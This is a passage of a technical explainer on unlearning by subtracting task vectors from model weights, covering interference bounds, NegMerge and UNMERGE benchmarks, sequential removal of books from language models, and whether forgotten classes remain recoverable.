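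They also compressed the eight task vectors into four and subtracted approximate reconstructions. With their best-known compression method, principal component analysis, target accuracy was 31.9% on the small encoder, compared with 24.0% for the original vectors, and 17.8% on the larger one, compared with 19.0%. These approximations may be good enough for negation, but they would make unmerging inexact.

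### How the side effects add up

Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the harm that negating one task does to another. Let C be the largest squared length of any task vector, ε the largest cosine between two of them (ignoring its sign), and κ the steepest curvature of the retained task's loss near its expert. If λ is at most 1, the retained task's loss rises by at most

κC(3/2 + ε)

In the proof, the retained task's expert is at θ₀ + τⱼ and the model after negation is at θ₀ − λτᵢ, so the distance between them is the length of τⱼ + λτᵢ. The square of this distance is at most 2C(1 + ε). Since the slope of the loss is zero at the expert, the new model's loss exceeds the expert's by at most κ/2 times that square, and therefore by at most κC(1 + ε). The proof then adds κC/2 for the difference in loss between the expert and the base model.

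That last term is unnecessary if fine-tuning lowered the loss, because the base model then starts out worse than the expert. The remaining bound is still loose. Zeng and colleagues try κ = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.2 as reasonable values for addition. With these values, the bound would allow negation to raise the loss by up to 6.8, or 4.8 without the last term. Guessing evenly among the 397 classes of everyday scenes gives a loss of only 6.0.

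The theorem thus supports the idea that short task vectors do little harm, but it gives no useful guarantee for real models. Its bound also depends more on the vectors' lengths than on the angles between them. Halving the lengths divides the bound by four, while going from perpendicular vectors to identical ones raises it from 1.5κC to 2.5κC.

Zeng and colleagues stop at one negation, but the same steps work for K of them. As an illustration, suppose someone subtracts K vectors at full size. The squared distance from the retained task's expert is then at most C(K + 1)(1 + Kε), and its loss exceeds the expert's by at most

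½κC(K + 1)(1 + Kε)

This grows in proportion to the number of removals if the vectors are perpendicular, but with any fixed overlap it eventually grows with the square of that number, as interference does in merging. The last two columns of the table show how small λ would have to be to keep the combined update as short as a single full-size negation, if every pair of subtracted vectors had a cosine of ε.

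| Removals | Bound, ε = 0 | Bound, ε = 0.1 | λ needed, ε = 0 | λ needed, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0κC | 1.1κC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.5κC | 11κC | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 50.5κC | 556κC | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Someone removing ten behaviours would have to apply each vector at about a quarter to a third of its strength, and some of the behaviours might then survive. The same trade-off forces λ down in a large merge. The actual harm could be much smaller than the bound, but it could also be larger at high K, because the weights would leave the region in which κ limits the curvature.

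Negation has one advantage over addition. It doesn't matter if the removed tasks damage one another, because the model no longer has to perform them. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) merges separately trained unlearning adapters for models that handle both text and images. It found that related removals could reinforce each other, but other combinations cancelled part of a removal or damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

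### Making one subtraction more precise

Smaller side effects would leave room for more removals. Kim, Han and Choe (2025) based *NegMerge*, a method first posted in 2024, on the observation that negation depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the expert. On the same target data, accuracy after negation varied by up to 15 points depending on the training settings.

The method fine-tunes 10 to 30 experts on the same target with different settings. For each weight that every expert moved in the same direction, it subtracts the average change. If three experts change a weight by +0.04, +0.02 and +0.03, the method subtracts 0.03. If one of them had lowered the weight, the method would leave it alone. Only 5–10% of the weights meet this condition. With ten experts and random signs, only about 0.2% would, so chance explains little of the agreement. But the experts all started from the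 same model and learned the same data, so they may also agree on changes that other tasks depend on.

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) starts with a model trained on everything at once and estimates which part of the weights' total change serves the unwanted classes. Despite its name, the method does not undo an earlier addition.

In each layer, UNMERGE finds the main directions of the inputs that come from images to be forgotten. It then subtracts the part of the weight change that responds to those directions, while protecting directions that the retained images also use. In the exact solution, the strength of the subtraction along each direction is

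1/(1 + q + pσ²)

Here σ measures, from 0 to 1, the overlap with the retained images' directions, p penalises that overlap, and q penalises the size of the edit. With p = 5 and q = 0.5, the edit has 67% strength along a direction that only the forgotten classes use and 15% along a fully shared one. A further coefficient scales the whole edit. The overlap penalty addresses the problem in the earlier four-weight layer, where the harm depended on how much the tasks' inputs overlapped.

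The table compares the methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained before it learned the classes. The first pair of columns shows averages over three separate requests, each to forget five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The second pair shows results for forgetting ten cat and dog classes out of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet.

| Method | Forgotten classes, CIFAR-100 | All test images, CIFAR-100 | Forgotten classes, TinyImageNet | All test images, TinyImageNet |
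|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.0% | 74.5% |
| Plain negation | 2.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 62.6% |
| NegMerge | 3.4% | 73.5% | 0.9% | 64.3% |
| Best version of UNMERGE | 0.1% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 73.6% |

NegMerge improved only slightly on plain negation here, whereas UNMERGE came close to matching retraining. Most of the side effects therefore seem avoidable when the unwanted classes have fairly distinct features. But each request removed its classes in a single edit, and Tang and colleagues leave testing a series of requests to future work. Their test on a language model is also only preliminary.

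### Ten books in ten steps

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested repeated negation on language models in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) on ten books from Project Gutenberg, then tried to remove the books one at a time, all ten from Llama and six from Mistral. After each step, they gave the model 100 tokens from a book and measured how closely its continuation matched the next 100. They also tracked general knowledge and conversational ability on two standard benchmarks.

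Plain task-vector subtraction reduced the copying but eventually destroyed the models' general ability. On Llama, this happened around the ninth removal. On Mistral, it happened after three to five. (The paper puts the collapse at the fifth step in one place and leaves out results after the third in another.)

Their own method lasted through all the removals on both models. It trains only the weights that matter most for the book and mixes in wrong continuations, then subtracts the resulting vector. The models' general ability still declined, and faster when they let every weight change.

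These are small numbers compared with the 20 image tasks that good merges can combine, but the way the vectors were made may be partly responsible. In repeated negation of this kind, each new vector comes from the model that the previous removal has already damaged:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (θₜ₋₁ fine-tuned on book t − θₜ₋₁)

Suppose, as a simplified example, that every book is easiest to predict when a certain weight is 1.0, and that the weight starts at 0.8. Fine-tuning on the first book moves it up by 0.2, so subtraction takes it down to 0.6. Fine-tuning on the second book moves it up by 0.4, and subtraction takes it to 0.2. Fine-tuning on the third moves it up by 0.8, and subtraction takes it to −0.6. The distance from 1.0 doubles each time. Subtracting three vectors computed from the original model would have taken the weight only to 0.2.

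Real fine-tuning usually covers only part of the distance. If each round covered a tenth, ten removals would multiply the distance by 2.6, compared with 2.0 if the vectors came from the original model. The problem is therefore serious only when the removed items are closely related and each round of fine-tuning is long.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar effect, called cascading degradation, in which earlier removals make later, related ones change the weights more. For the same degree of forgetting, each removal in a series reduced the model's general ability more than removing the same data from a fresh copy did, and the difference grew along the series. This shows that the removals interact, but not how well one model could forget all the data, because each fresh copy had to forget only one part of it.

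*CATA* (2026) computes every vector from the original model, which avoids the doubling. For each request, it keeps only the largest changes, then elects a sign for each weight across all the requests so far, much as TIES does. As with TIES, a larger share of the kept changes is likely to be overruled as requests accumulate, which could weaken some of the removals.

There is little evidence on longer series of subtractions. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes unlearning by task arithmetic as underexplored, and no published study appears to have subtracted hundreds of behaviours from one model.

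### Steady decline or sudden collapse?

Dou and colleagues describe the loss of general ability under plain negation as sudden. The doubling in the one-weight example would also look sudden, since the last three steps cover seven eighths of the total distance. Doubling could therefore explain a collapse without a threshold in the weights' capacity. Dou and colleagues also subtract every vector at full size, and a smaller coefficient might have delayed the collapse.

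Other unlearning methods show both patterns. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed news articles in four successive rounds, using training instead of weight arithmetic. The basic method, SimNPO, trains the model to avoid the unwanted text. The methods in the other two rows add a term that pushes the model's internal representations of that text away from its other representations. The scores measure the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

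| Method | 1 removal | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| With the full extra term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| With a weaker extra term | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

After two removals, the weaker version looked at least as good as the others, but a third removal ruined it. So testing only one or two removals is a poor guide to how many a model can withstand. With the full extra term, the score stayed nearly level, but later removals were less effective than earlier ones.

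Repeated unlearning can fail to remove the target data, as well as damage general ability. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and found that later removals worked less well while earlier ones wore off. On average, accuracy on the last data to be forgotten was about 33% higher than when the same method had to forget only that data. The methods' weight changes also shrank over time, the opposite of cascading degradation, so neither pattern is universal. Dou and colleagues likewise found that removed books could reappear at later steps with every unlearning algorithm they tried. Counting successful removals therefore requires retesting the earlier ones after each new removal.

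### Removed or only hidden?

Ren and colleagues point out that data protection law may require real removal, whereas hiding an output may be enough to block harmful knowledge. Low accuracy on the unwanted task is consistent with either. Tang and colleagues barred an unedited classifier from choosing the forgotten labels, which removes nothing from the weights. This matched retraining on their combined accuracy score and on a test for identifying which images the model was trained on.

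A more revealing test is to train a simple classifier on the model's internal features and see whether it can still recognize the forgotten classes. Tang and colleagues found that it could after every approximate method they tested, including plain negation, NegMerge and UNMERGE. This rules out the claim that these methods erase all information about a class. It doesn't prove that the original training data left a trace, because features learned from other images may be enough to recognize a tree.

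Removing a concept also differs from removing particular data. Tang and colleagues tried to make a model forget half of the training images of each tree class. A ResNet-50 retrained from scratch without those images scored 71% on the deleted half and 99.9% on the remaining half. UNMERGE lowered accuracy on both halves to about 72%. It weakened the model's ability to recognize trees in general, so it would not suit a person who wanted only their own photographs deleted.

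Unmerging can meet such a request if the person's data was used to train a separate expert, because the remaining weights are exactly those of a merge that never included that expert. But if the base model was pretrained on the same photographs, unmerging does not remove what it learned from them.
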